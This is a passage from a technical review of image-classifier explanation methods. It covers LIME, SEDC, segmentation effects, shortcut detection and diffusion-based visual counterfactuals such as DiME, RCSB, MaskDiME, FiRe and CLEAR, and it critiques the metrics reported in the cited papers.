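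The weight w_i is the score of segment i. A large positive weight means that the class probability tended to be higher in the copies where the segment was visible.

The weighting in step 4 is meant to keep the fit close to the original image, but most copies are far from it. If each of 50 segments has an even chance of staying, about 99.7% of the copies are missing between 15 and 35 segments. Telnoff and colleagues measure D as the square root of the number of missing segments and set σ to 1. A copy missing 25 segments then has a weight of 0.007, compared with 0.37 for a copy missing one. But copies missing only one segment almost never occur, so the scores mostly describe how the classifier treats half-blank pictures, where missingness bias is strong.

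The weights largely determine what the fit measures. Kang and colleagues note that if all the weight goes to the complete image and the copies that lack one region, the fit reproduces the single-removal drops. Lundberg and Lee showed that another set of weights produces Shapley values. With any weights, a linear fit gives each region one number regardless of what else is visible, so it can't show that two cues can substitute for each other.

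LIME's results vary less from run to run when it uses more copies, and images with more segments need more copies. One check on the fit is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. If R² is low, the scores summarize the classifier poorly, even if they are the same in every run.

### SEDC: a small set that changes the answer

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, look for a set of segments whose removal changes the predicted class. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its segments leaves the class unchanged. Their search method, SEDC, works as follows:

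1. Remove each segment on its own. If any removal changes the class, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the set whose removal has lowered the class score most so far, and add each of the other segments to it in turn.
3. Repeat step 2 until at least one set changes the class. The search can return to a smaller set if that set now has the largest drop, but it expands each set only once.
4. If several sets change the class, keep the one with the largest drop.

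The first husky classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, scores 0.7 when the dog is removed and 0.8 when the snow is removed, so neither removal alone changes its answer. SEDC keeps the dog removed, because that lowered the score more, and then removes the snow too. The score falls to 0.1 and the answer changes. SEDC therefore returns the dog and snow together, which correctly shows that the classifier needs at least one of them to keep its answer.

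SEDC can miss the smallest set when cues are redundant. Suppose a photograph shows two huskies on snow. Removing either dog alone has no effect on the score, while removing the snow lowers it slightly. The search then starts with the snow and may end with the snow and both dogs, even if removing just the two dogs would have been enough. Vermeire and Martens therefore suggest testing all smaller combinations within the result. On 100 photographs of cats, they found a smaller set in two cases and none in 96. In the other two, the sets had 16 and 23 segments, which left too many combinations to check within 15 seconds.

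In one example, SEDC divided a photograph of a chihuahua into 37 Quickshift segments and removed segments by replacing them with the image's average colour. With two segments near the nose removed, the classifier, MobileNet V2, labelled the image "French bulldog". SEDC also identified the nose when it used SLIC segments or plain squares, and when it filled the removed segments with blur or random pixels. Agreement across segmentations and fillings is much better evidence than a single result, because it can't be explained by a particular choice of segments or filling.

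Vermeire and Martens also ran SEDC, LIME and SHAP ten times on each of the 100 cat photographs. They took as many top-scoring segments from LIME and SHAP as SEDC had needed.

| | SEDC | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments shared by all ten runs | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Results whose removal changes the class | 100% | 49% | 62% |
| Average time | 2.8 s | 26.1 s | 34.8 s |

SEDC scores 100% by design, since it has no random step and stops only once the class has changed. Removing LIME's top segments changed the class in fewer than half of the cases, although in every case some set of the same size would have changed it. A high LIME score therefore doesn't mean that the model's answer depends on the segment.

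A variant, SEDC-T, searches for segments whose removal produces a class chosen in advance, which can help explain a classifier's mistakes. In a photograph of a beacon that the classifier had labelled a missile, SEDC-T removed part of the background where clouds looked like a missile's exhaust plume, and the label changed to "beacon". SEDC-T found segments whose removal corrected the label for 1,831 of 2,121 misclassified images, within 15 seconds per image. Many of its failures were on photographs that showed two things with ImageNet labels, such as a computer mouse on a desk, where the classifier's original label was arguably correct.

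### What happens when a segmenter splits the dog

All of these scores belong to segments, so they can change when the segments change, even if the model and photograph stay the same. For example, a segmenter might cut the dog into two halves, either of which is enough for the first husky classifier to recognise the dog.

| | Dog as one segment | Dog as two segments |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing dog segment | 0.2 | 0 for each half |
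| Drop from removing snow | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of dog segment | 0.45 | 0.27 for each half |
| Shapley value of snow | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Smallest set that changes the answer | Dog and snow | Both halves and snow |

When the segmentation splits the dog into two regions, removing one region at a time suggests that only the snow matters. The Shapley values are less distorted, but the snow's value still falls from 0.35 to 0.27, even though the classifier treats snow exactly as before. A ranking would also put the snow level with each half of the dog. To compare the dog with the snow, a researcher has to remove both halves together.

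### Comparing segmentations by what people expect

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in practice. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in photographs of blood cells, and it reached a test accuracy of 96.4%. They then picked 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and kept the 85 that the network classified correctly. For each one, they marked the relevant area by hand and measured its overlap (IoU) with the segment LIME ranked highest.

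| Segments | Average overlap with hand-marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

Compact Watershed grows regions outwards from a set of starting points and keeps them similar in size. The results show that the choice of segments strongly affects LIME's output, but not which output is closest to the network's behaviour. Schallner and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise the same overlap that they then reported. They also treated the hand-marked area as the truth about the network, writing that Felzenszwalb segments sometimes lead LIME to highlight regions that are not important for the decision. They mistook agreement with people for faithfulness, which means that the scores match what the model uses. If the network had relied on the colour of the stain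 around the parasite, a correct explanation would have scored badly.

### A network whose relevant pixels are known

Faithfulness is easier to measure in a network built by hand. Zhang and colleagues explain why training one on artificial images isn't enough. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified both correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but the centre objects only half the time. The network had learned to use only the edge objects, although its designers considered both relevant.

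For AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights themselves. Each image contains four patches on a dark background, each patch in its own colour, and the network counts the pixels of each colour and names the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect. If a_j is the score that an explanation gives to pixel j, and g_j is 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 for any other (ignoring the direction of the effect), then

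precision = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|a_j| and recall = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|g_j|.

Precision falls if the explanation highlights irrelevant pixels, and recall falls if it misses relevant ones. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). LIME's F1 was below the main test's pass mark of 0.5 when it used Felzenszwalb segments. LIME passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 with Quickshift segments, and it passed at both thresholds with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM).

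These are good results for SAM, given how the images are built. About half of the pixels inside each patch have the background colour. Even with a perfect outline of every patch, LIME's precision could only be about 0.5, because every pixel in a segment gets the same score. With perfect recall, F1 would be about 0.67.

This comparison doesn't depend on human expectations, so it does test faithfulness. But the test images show coloured shapes against a plain background, which suit a segmenter that outlines objects. A trained network may rely on textures or small parts of an object, in which case SAM's outlines could be less suitable than superpixels.

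Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to test deletion and insertion scores. They made it respond unpredictably to colours outside its design, much as a trained network may respond to out-of-distribution images. They ranked eight explanation methods by F1 for the pixels that count in favour of the answer, and then by their deletion and insertion scores, with black in place of missing pixels. The rank correlation with the F1 ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. Without the unpredictable responses, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.42. LIME ranked first by F1, but integrated gradients, which ranked seventh by F1, ranked first by both deletion and insertion. A better deletion or insertion score is therefore weak evidence that one segmentation makes LIME more faithful than another.

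### LIME and SHAP with Segment Anything

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's superpixels with SAM's masks. Like Walther and colleagues' procedure, it prompts SAM with a grid of points and discards very small masks. It then arranges the masks in a tree, placing any mask that lies inside a larger one, such as a door within a car, under the larger mask. Pixels without a mask join the nearest segment, and LIME scores the segments at the top level of the tree. If the user wants more detail, a second round splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts.

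Knab and colleagues compared this with four older segmentation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional network EfficientNetB4. They adjusted the older methods to give about as many segments as SAM, 21 per image on average, so a difference in the number of segments can't explain the results. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments with unusually high scores.

| Segments | Class changes if explanation is removed | Class stays if only explanation is kept | Average rating by people (1–5) |
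|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72% | 77% | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39% | 74% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33% | 68% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43% | 71% | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44% | 79% | 2.59 |

SAM's segments were far more often necessary for the answer, but no more often sufficient than those from Watershed. Part of the advantage may come from size, since the explanations with SAM covered somewhat more of the image. SAM's segments also tend to contain a whole object. Removing such a segment leaves no other part of the object for the model to use, whereas removing SLIC segments may leave half of it. A fair control would remove randomly chosen SAM segments of the same total size.

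The ratings came from 87 people recruited online, who saw explanations for 20 of the photographs and judged how well each explanation fitted the predicted class. They chose SAM's version as the best in 60% of cases. Their judgments measure how convincing an explanation looks, and whole objects naturally look convincing. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works, and they report the removal tests separately, which avoids the mistake in the malaria study.

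*A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that professional annotators helped produce the first 4.3 million masks for SAM's training, so DSEG-LIME's segments also depend on human judgments.

According to Knab and colleagues, Explain Any Concept, introduced by Sun and colleagues in 2023, also uses SAM's segments but scores them with SHAP instead of LIME. Having fewer, larger segments makes Shapley values easier to estimate, though exact values for 21 segments would still take about two million masked images. The scores also still depend on how SAM divides the image. If SAM puts a watermark and the sky in one segment, they share one Shapley value, however accurate the estimate.

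### Hidden codes in scanned documents

Telnoff and colleagues studied a known shortcut that is easy to miss. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes. Many of the scans carry printed identification codes specific to a class. Earlier researchers had found that covering these codes makes classifiers lose much of their accuracy, and that standard LIME fails to reveal this reliance on the codes.

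Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms, dividing the pages into regions in different ways. In some versions, a text-recognition program drew a box around each piece of text. In others, they laid a grid over the page. They filled removed regions with black.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
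| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' conclusion that regions should follow the structure of a document. The 4 × 4 grid gives the most consistent results, even though it cuts through words and tables. It has only 16 regions, so LIME has few weights to estimate. The text boxes with the fine 30 × 10 grid follow the text but give less consistent results than SLIC.

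The scores for text boxes also depend heavily on what happens to the rest of the page. When LIME could black out the rest of the page as another region, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and the deletion score rose from 0.031 to 0.359, although the text boxes were the same. When the text boxes are the only regions, the paper around them apparently stays visible throughout. A white page with some black boxes is probably a less unusual input for the network than a black page with a few strips of text, so part of the advantage of using only text boxes may come from milder missingness bias.

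The test with the codes is more direct. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. In those 15, LIME with SLIC placed the code among the top five segments only five times. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so an analyst looking at the top few segments would have missed it. SLIC had merged the small code with the blank paper around it or divided it among several segments.

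Nobody would expect a classifier to recognise an invoice by its reference number, so human expectation can't explain this result. The result does have a selection problem, because the 15 documents are those in which text boxes had already succeeded, and SLIC may have found the code in some of the other 45. Covering only the code in each document would show directly whether the network relied on it there. Text boxes also make shortcuts in text easier to find than other shortcuts, because LIME can't score a stamp or a dark edge left by the scanner when it uses only text boxes.

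### Counterfactual Frequency tables

A result for one photograph may be a peculiarity of that photograph, and looking through thousands of explanations takes too long. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, count results over a whole dataset. They use a segmenter that also names its segments, edit one segment at a time, and record whether the predicted class changes. For a label l, such as "grass", the count is

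CoF(l) = Σ_x Σ_j 1[label(S_xj) = l and g(i_x, S_xj) ≠ c_x].

Here S_xj is the j-th segment of image i_x, c_x is the original prediction, and g gives the prediction after the edit. The term 1[…] is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If editing the grass changes the class in 30 images, "grass" gets a count of 30, assuming one grass segment per image.

Hinns and Martens first checked the method on a shortcut they had built. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave the background a different colour for each digit. A small network trained on these images reached nearly 100% accuracy. When they changed each background to the colour of the next digit, the table listed "background" at 100% for all ten digits. This confirms that the procedure works in a simple case, but the test was easy because the background was the only segment they defined.

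An image generator replaced the water with grass in photographs of rowing boats, and a standard ResNet-50 classified the edited images. The predicted class changed for 68.8% of the segments labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". The classifier seems to rely heavily on the setting, but the edit also added grass, which is evidence for other classes. In one example, the generator also altered the passengers' faces and added text. Repainting the water as different water would show how much of the effect comes from the repainting itself.

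The same experiment shows why the denominator matters. Editing a sea segment was slightly more likely to change the class than editing a river segment. Rivers look more important by their share of all class changes (55.1%, against 44.9% for seas) only because there were more river segments.

This difference is much larger for rare shortcuts. Hinns and Martens trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs. Removing a watermark changed the predicted class in 1.2% of all training images, well below trees (5.3%) and grass (4.6%). When changes were counted per detected segment, watermarks ranked first at 24.5%, just ahead of banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%), while trees ranked fifth at 16.3%. This ranking is also uncertain, because an image generator filled in the watermarks while the other segments were only blurred.

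The watermark could appear in the table only because Hinns and Martens added a second segmenter and prompted it with the word "watermark". Their general segmenter uses the 133 labels of COCO's full-scene version, which don't include "watermark". Without the second segmenter, the watermark would have been part of the grass or sky, or of a region labelled "unrecognised". Someone who doesn't already suspect watermarks would not find them in such a table, however many images it covers.

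The table also misses redundant cues, because Hinns and Martens edit only one segment at a time. The husky photograph with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 would add nothing to the row for "dog" or the row for "snow", since removing either one alone leaves the score above 0.5. A dataset full of such photographs would produce an empty table even for a classifier that relies on snow. Using SEDC to search for larger sets of segments and counting the labels in each set would capture these cues, but it would require many more runs.

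### Token-removal indices

Kang and colleagues' indices for vision transformers don't need a name for the shortcut. They compare the influence of tokens outside the box around the object with that of tokens inside it. The ratio of the two largest influences, described earlier, is the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI). A second index, A-TSI, uses averages instead:

A-TSI = (average influence outside the box) / (average influence inside the box).

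M-TSI and A-TSI can differ widely. Suppose a ball fills one token with an influence of 0.05, a player's face fills another with an influence of 0.10, and the other 194 tokens have no influence. M-TSI is 2, which reflects the face's influence. A-TSI is about 0.01, because the average outside the box includes the 194 tokens with no influence. A-TSI is better suited to cues that cover much of the background, such as snow.

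Both indices also vary with the size of the object. For images that all three tested models classified correctly, the label-only transformer's average M-TSI fell from 0.88 for objects of up to 40 tokens to 0.51 for objects of 121 to 160 tokens. Its average A-TSI rose from 0.37 to 0.64 over the same range. Differences between classes in their average index therefore partly reflect differences in object size. Replacing the boxes with exact outlines of the objects usually changed the indices by less than 0.05.

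Kang and colleagues conclude that models rely less on features outside the box when they classify an image correctly. The label-only model's average M-TSI was 0.64 overall for images that all three models classified correctly and 0.94 for those that at least one got wrong. But for objects of 121 to 160 tokens, the first group scored higher, at 0.51 against 0.39. The order also reverses for the model first trained with MAE, but not for the one first trained with DINO. The overall difference may partly reflect smaller objects in the second group.

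A high index doesn't show what the model used. Besides the watermarks and faulty boxes mentioned earlier, Kang and colleagues found high values for images of people next to sports equipment, and for nearly identical photographs labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". In the last case, the model may be using the rest of the keyboard to recognise the space bar, and the index doesn't distinguish this from relying on a watermark.

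## Finding a small edit that changes the model's decision

The tests so far remove a region and record the effect on the model's answer. For a visual counterfactual explanation, the tester instead picks a new answer, called the target class, and searches for a small, realistic edit that makes the model give that answer.

### Why a search over pixels finds noise

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the basic objective as

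L(x′) = λ · L_pred(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x),

where x is the original image, x′ the edited one and y′ the target class. The search looks for the x′ that makes L smallest. L_pred measures how far the prediction is from the target. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, which falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. D is the distance between the two images, for example the total difference between their pixels. A higher λ accepts larger edits in return for a more confident answer. The edit should also look realistic, but this formula has no term for that.

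Without such a term, the search tends to produce an adversarial example, an image with a change that people can't see but that flips the classifier's answer. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x_adv = x − η · sign(∇ₓ L_pred(f(x), y′)).

The fast gradient sign method shifts every colour value in an image by the same small amount η, each in whichever direction lowers the loss for the target class. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 colour values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and each shifts by 0.01. If the target's raw score changes by 0.001 per unit of shift in each value, the score rises by about 1.5. With the other classes' scores unchanged, that multiplies the target's odds by about 4.5, although the picture looks the same.

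The distance term makes this worse. The noise in this example moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.9. Changing every colour value by 0.3 in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels moves it 0.3 × √7,500 = 26. A search that penalises distance will therefore return the noise rather than the visible edit.

Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples give more meaningful edits, but Oueslati and colleagues point out that these classifiers are often much less accurate. They are also different models, so their edits don't explain the original classifier. Most methods instead restrict what the search may put into the image, either to material from real photographs or to content that is plausible under a generative model.

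### Swapping cells with a second photograph

Goyal and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that takes its material from a real photograph of the target class. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, describe it and build on it. It works on the classifier's features:

1. Split the classifier in two. The first part, F, turns an image into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors, and the second part turns the grid into class probabilities.
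2. Compute the grids for the original photograph I and for a photograph I′ of the target class.
3. Try replacing each of the 49 cells of the first grid with each of the 49 cells of the second. Of these 2,401 swaps, keep the one that raises the target's probability most.
4. Repeat step 3 until the predicted class changes.

The final grid is

F(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ F(I) + a ∘ P F(I′),

where a is 1 for replaced cells and 0 for the others, P rearranges the cells of the second grid, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell.

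Vandenhende and colleagues tested this on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. A VGG-16, an older convolutional network, needed 5.5 swaps on average before its answer changed. Many swaps made little sense to a human viewer, such as replacing a wing with a head. The two swapped cells showed the same body part in only 8.3% of cases.

Their own version adds a term to the search that favors swaps between similar parts, with similarity measured by a separate network trained without labels. It also uses several photographs of the target class. It tries only the 10% of swaps with the best match, which cuts the time per explanation from 10.8 to 1.15 seconds. The share of matching parts rose to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell to 3.9.

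Fewer swaps were needed because there were more photographs to choose from. With a single photograph, the matching term increased the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8, because it discouraged some of the swaps that affected the classifier most. If a classifier responds to a head placed where a wing should be, its decision may depend only on whether that head is present, regardless of its position. The matched version is easier to understand, but it can hide this.

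WSAE-Net, which Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) introduced in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, uses a segmenter to exclude all background cells from the search. This saves time and keeps the explanation on the object. But the search then skips background such as the snow behind a husky, so it can't find a shortcut there.

All of these methods edit features, and there may be no photograph that would produce the edited grid. Each cell also carries information from well beyond its own square of the image. To confirm a swap, a tester should make the corresponding change in the image and rerun the whole classifier.

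### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier

Diffusion models can produce a complete edited image. The usual procedure adds noise to the photograph and then removes it again, while pushing the result towards the target class. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, give the noisy image at step t as

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Their full process has 200 steps, but the edit starts from step 60, so much of the original image's layout survives.

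A trained network then predicts the noise in z_t and removes a little of it at each step. To steer the result, classifier guidance uses Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(z_t | y′) = ∇ log p(z_t) + ∇ log p(y′ | z_t).

The first term on the right points towards more typical images and comes from the diffusion model. The second points towards images that the classifier assigns to the target class. In practice, the procedure changes the predicted noise from ε_θ to

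ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y′ | z_t).

The difficulty is that the classifier under test learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image may be meaningless. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2022, deals with this as follows:

1. Take the current noisy image and remove all of its noise without any guidance, to obtain a clean image x_t.
2. Run the classifier on x_t and compute the loss λ_c L_class + λ_p L_perc + λ_l L_1. The first part rewards the target class. The second compares x_t with the original in the features of another network, and the third compares them pixel by pixel.
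3. Divide the gradient of this loss by √ᾱ_t and use it to steer one denoising step of the noisy image.
4. Repeat until no noise is left. If the answer hasn't changed, start again with a higher λ_c.

Step 1 makes DiME slow. Starting from step 60, it needs 60 denoising steps for the first clean image, 59 for the second, and so on, for a total of 1,830. Oueslati and colleagues report around 1,800 per explanation.

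DVCE, also from 2022, makes a single pass. It penalises distance from the original image and uses the gradient of a second, adversarially robust classifier to stabilise the guidance. This produces more realistic images, but some of their content may reflect the second classifier.

FastDiME (2024) and several later methods replace DiME's step 1 with a direct estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t.

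Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ᾱ_t is 0.64, and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575, which is close to 0.5. With heavier noise, √ᾱ_t is smaller, so the same prediction error changes the estimate more and the classifier receives a worse image.

### What the usual measures test

Papers on these methods usually report three kinds of number. The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the features of a set of edited images with those of real ones, and a lower value is supposed to mean more realistic images. Distance or similarity measures compare each edited image with its original.

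An adversarial example can do well on all three measures. It flips the model's decision, it is extremely close to the original, and its FID is probably low because it looks like the original photograph. These measures can therefore miss the failure that the generative model is meant to prevent.

FID can also favour edited images simply because large parts of them are unchanged, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A variant called sFID reduces this bias by splitting the data in half and comparing the edited images from one half with the real images from the other. The two scores can differ greatly: for smiles in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, MaskDiME has an FID of 2.51 and an sFID of 18.1.

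Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, propose a stricter flip rate. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and count an edit only if both classifiers switch to the target class. Noise tailored to the first classifier's weights is less likely to change the second's decision. In one test, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the training images. The stricter flip rate was 0.0% for ACE, 6.0% for DiME, 6.5% for FastDiME, 17.5% for Bender and Morik's own method, and 36.0% for another method called SCE. ACE here is a 2023 method that starts from an adversarial attack and cleans it up with a diffusion model, not Ghorbani and colleagues' concept method of the same name.

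The remaining edits may not all be adversarial, since some may not have changed the first classifier's decision either, and the second classifier may have learned a slightly different rule. But these figures are far below the flip rates of 95% or more that DiME and ACE achieve for smiles in CelebA-HQ, so a high flip rate on portraits is weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

### Allowing changes in one region only

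An edit that affects the whole picture is hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an existing method had edited until the classifier labeled it a bulbul, another bird. The edit had changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, and any of these changes could have caused the new label.

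Their method, RCSB, changes only a region R that the tester chooses in advance. It samples an image x from

p(x | argmax f(x) = y′, (1 − R) ∘ x = (1 − R) ∘ x*),

where x* is the original and R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The first condition requires the target class, and the second requires every pixel outside the region to stay the same. RCSB uses an inpainting model that starts from the picture with noise in the region, so the classifier always sees the real surroundings. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the filling towards the target class. Starting from a partly noisy version of the old content keeps more of it.

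The region to edit can come from a heatmap, from a segmenter given a text prompt, or from the tester painting it by hand. To select the region automatically, RCSB adds up a heatmap's values within small square cells and takes the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image, such as 10%. Without the grouping into cells, the region would consist of scattered dots.

If RCSB edits only the jay's head and the model's answer becomes "bulbul", the changed head must have caused it, because nothing else is different. The method can also find several edits that are each enough to change the label. In one photograph, colouring either a cat's paws or its snout like a tiger's changed the label to "tiger". In another, turning only one of two cucumbers into a zucchini was enough to change the label.

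Editing a region can change the classifier's decision even if the region didn't contribute to the original one, so RCSB and removal test different things. Let x_R be the original content of the region and x_rest the rest of the image. Removal compares the score for (x_R, x_rest) with the score after neutral content replaces x_R. RCSB tests whether any realistic content r would make the classifier assign (r, x_rest) to the target class. In a photograph of a cat beside an empty patch of lawn, for example, removing the patch may have no effect because the classifier ignores it, but a search could paint a tiger there and change the decision.

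One of Sobieski and colleagues' experiments shows how often this could matter. They paired photographs with irregular masks at random, without regard to the animal or the classifier, and used RCSB to try to turn zebras into sorrels (a kind of horse), cheetahs into cougars, and Egyptian cats into Persian cats, and vice versa.

| Region | Zebra – sorrel | Cheetah – cougar | Egyptian – Persian cat |
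|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random mask, 10–20% of image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random mask, 20–30% of image | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

These flip rates, which Sobieski and colleagues present as a sign of RCSB's versatility, are a problem for a test of reliance because a successful flip hardly distinguishes the animal from an arbitrary region. Some of the random masks will have covered part of the animal, which weakens the comparison. A tester should still run the same search on other regions of equal size and compare how strong the guidance has to be, just as a deletion score needs to be compared with the score for a random ranking. What RCSB paints also matters. Tiger stripes on the cat's own paws suggest that the model relies on coat pattern, while a whole new tiger on the lawn gives no evidence about whether it relies on the lawn.

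### Masks that follow the classifier's gradient

RCSB's region stays fixed during the search. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed region can't adapt as the picture changes, for example when a smile alters the shape of a face. MaskDiME therefore recomputes the region at every denoising step:

1. Estimate the clean image and compute the gradient of the classification loss for each of its pixels.
2. Select the pixels with the largest gradients, for instance the top 5% for smiles. They form the mask M in which the noisy image may change.
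3. Update the noisy image only there: z_{t−1} = M ∘ (guided step) + (1 − M) ∘ (original with matching noise).
4. Within M, select a smaller set of pixels with the very largest gradients. Only these may change in the clean image that the classifier sees next.

On the smaller portraits of CelebA, the same search without masks changed the model's answer for every image but had an FID of 15.94. A fixed mask reduced the FID to 4.21, and the moving masks to 0.71. The flip rate was at least 99.7% in all three cases, so flip rate alone would not have revealed the difference in FID. MaskDiME is also more than 30 times faster than DiME, mainly because it estimates the clean image directly.

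*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works at one fixed noise level instead of moving through several. It mixes 60% image with 40% noise and improves this mixture up to 15 times. At each update, a separate model turns the mixture into a clean image in one step, and the classifier's gradient determines the next change. Because the changes build up in the same mixture, FiRe keeps every region it has selected so far open to editing. A second mask, with soft edges, controls which changes are visible.

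FiRe pushes the image less strongly towards the target as the target's probability approaches 0.85, and stops when the probability reaches that value. Without this early stop, the edits for smiles in CelebA-HQ had an FID of 3.47 instead of 1.98 and changed more attributes other than the smile. Zeng and colleagues also used FiRe to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays, since a pacemaker can act as a shortcut in diagnosis. The edits flipped the classifier's answer every time, with an FID of 17.4 against 22.0 for MaskDiME. Because the researchers had chosen the pacemaker as the target, this result doesn't show whether FiRe can discover a cue that they don't already know about.

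Methods that work on a compressed version of the image are faster, but compressing and decompressing a photograph slightly changes every part of it. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by copying back the original pixels everywhere outside its final mask, which reduces the average squared error there from 0.011 to zero. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the copying guarantees this result, so it doesn't show that the mask is in the right place or that its border is seamless.

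CLEAR also handles conflicts between the generator and the classifier. Its generator predicts a direction v in which the compressed image should move to become more realistic, while the classifier pushes it in a direction u. If the two point partly against each other, CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and keeps only a share 1 − β of the first, where

β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1.

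If v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.2, 1), the cosine is −0.20 and β is 0.39, so the push becomes (−0.12, 1). With the same v and u = (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71 and β is 1, so the push becomes (0, 1). On the smile task, keeping all of the opposing part gave an FID of 4.47, removing all of it gave 3.66, and CLEAR's compromise gave 2.18.

The methods share some benchmarks. One measure is MNAC, the average number of attributes an edit changes when it shouldn't, such as hair colour when the edit is meant only to add a smile.

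| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: sFID | Smile: MNAC | Smile: flip rate | Zebra – sorrel: FID | Zebra – sorrel: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| DVCE | – | – | – | – | 33.1 | 57.8% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 99.9% | – | – |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

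CLEAR's published comparison leaves out FiRe, a method from the same group. On smiles, FiRe has the better FID and CLEAR has the better sFID, both by small margins. On ImageNet, RCSB still has by far the lowest FID, despite its fixed region. DiME did well on portraits but failed completely on ImageNet.

None of these numbers measures whether a mask covers what the classifier relies on. The masks come from gradients or heatmaps, so they share the weaknesses of those methods, and Guo and colleagues warn that the gradients are noisy on ImageNet. The researchers also set the mask size by hand. CLEAR allows 5% of the image for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. FiRe and CLEAR keep only the largest connected area at each step, so in a photograph with a husky on either side, the mask might cover only one. Because these settings partly determine how compact an edit is, a compact edit isn't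 evidence that the classifier relies on only a small part of the image.

### One sufficient change among many

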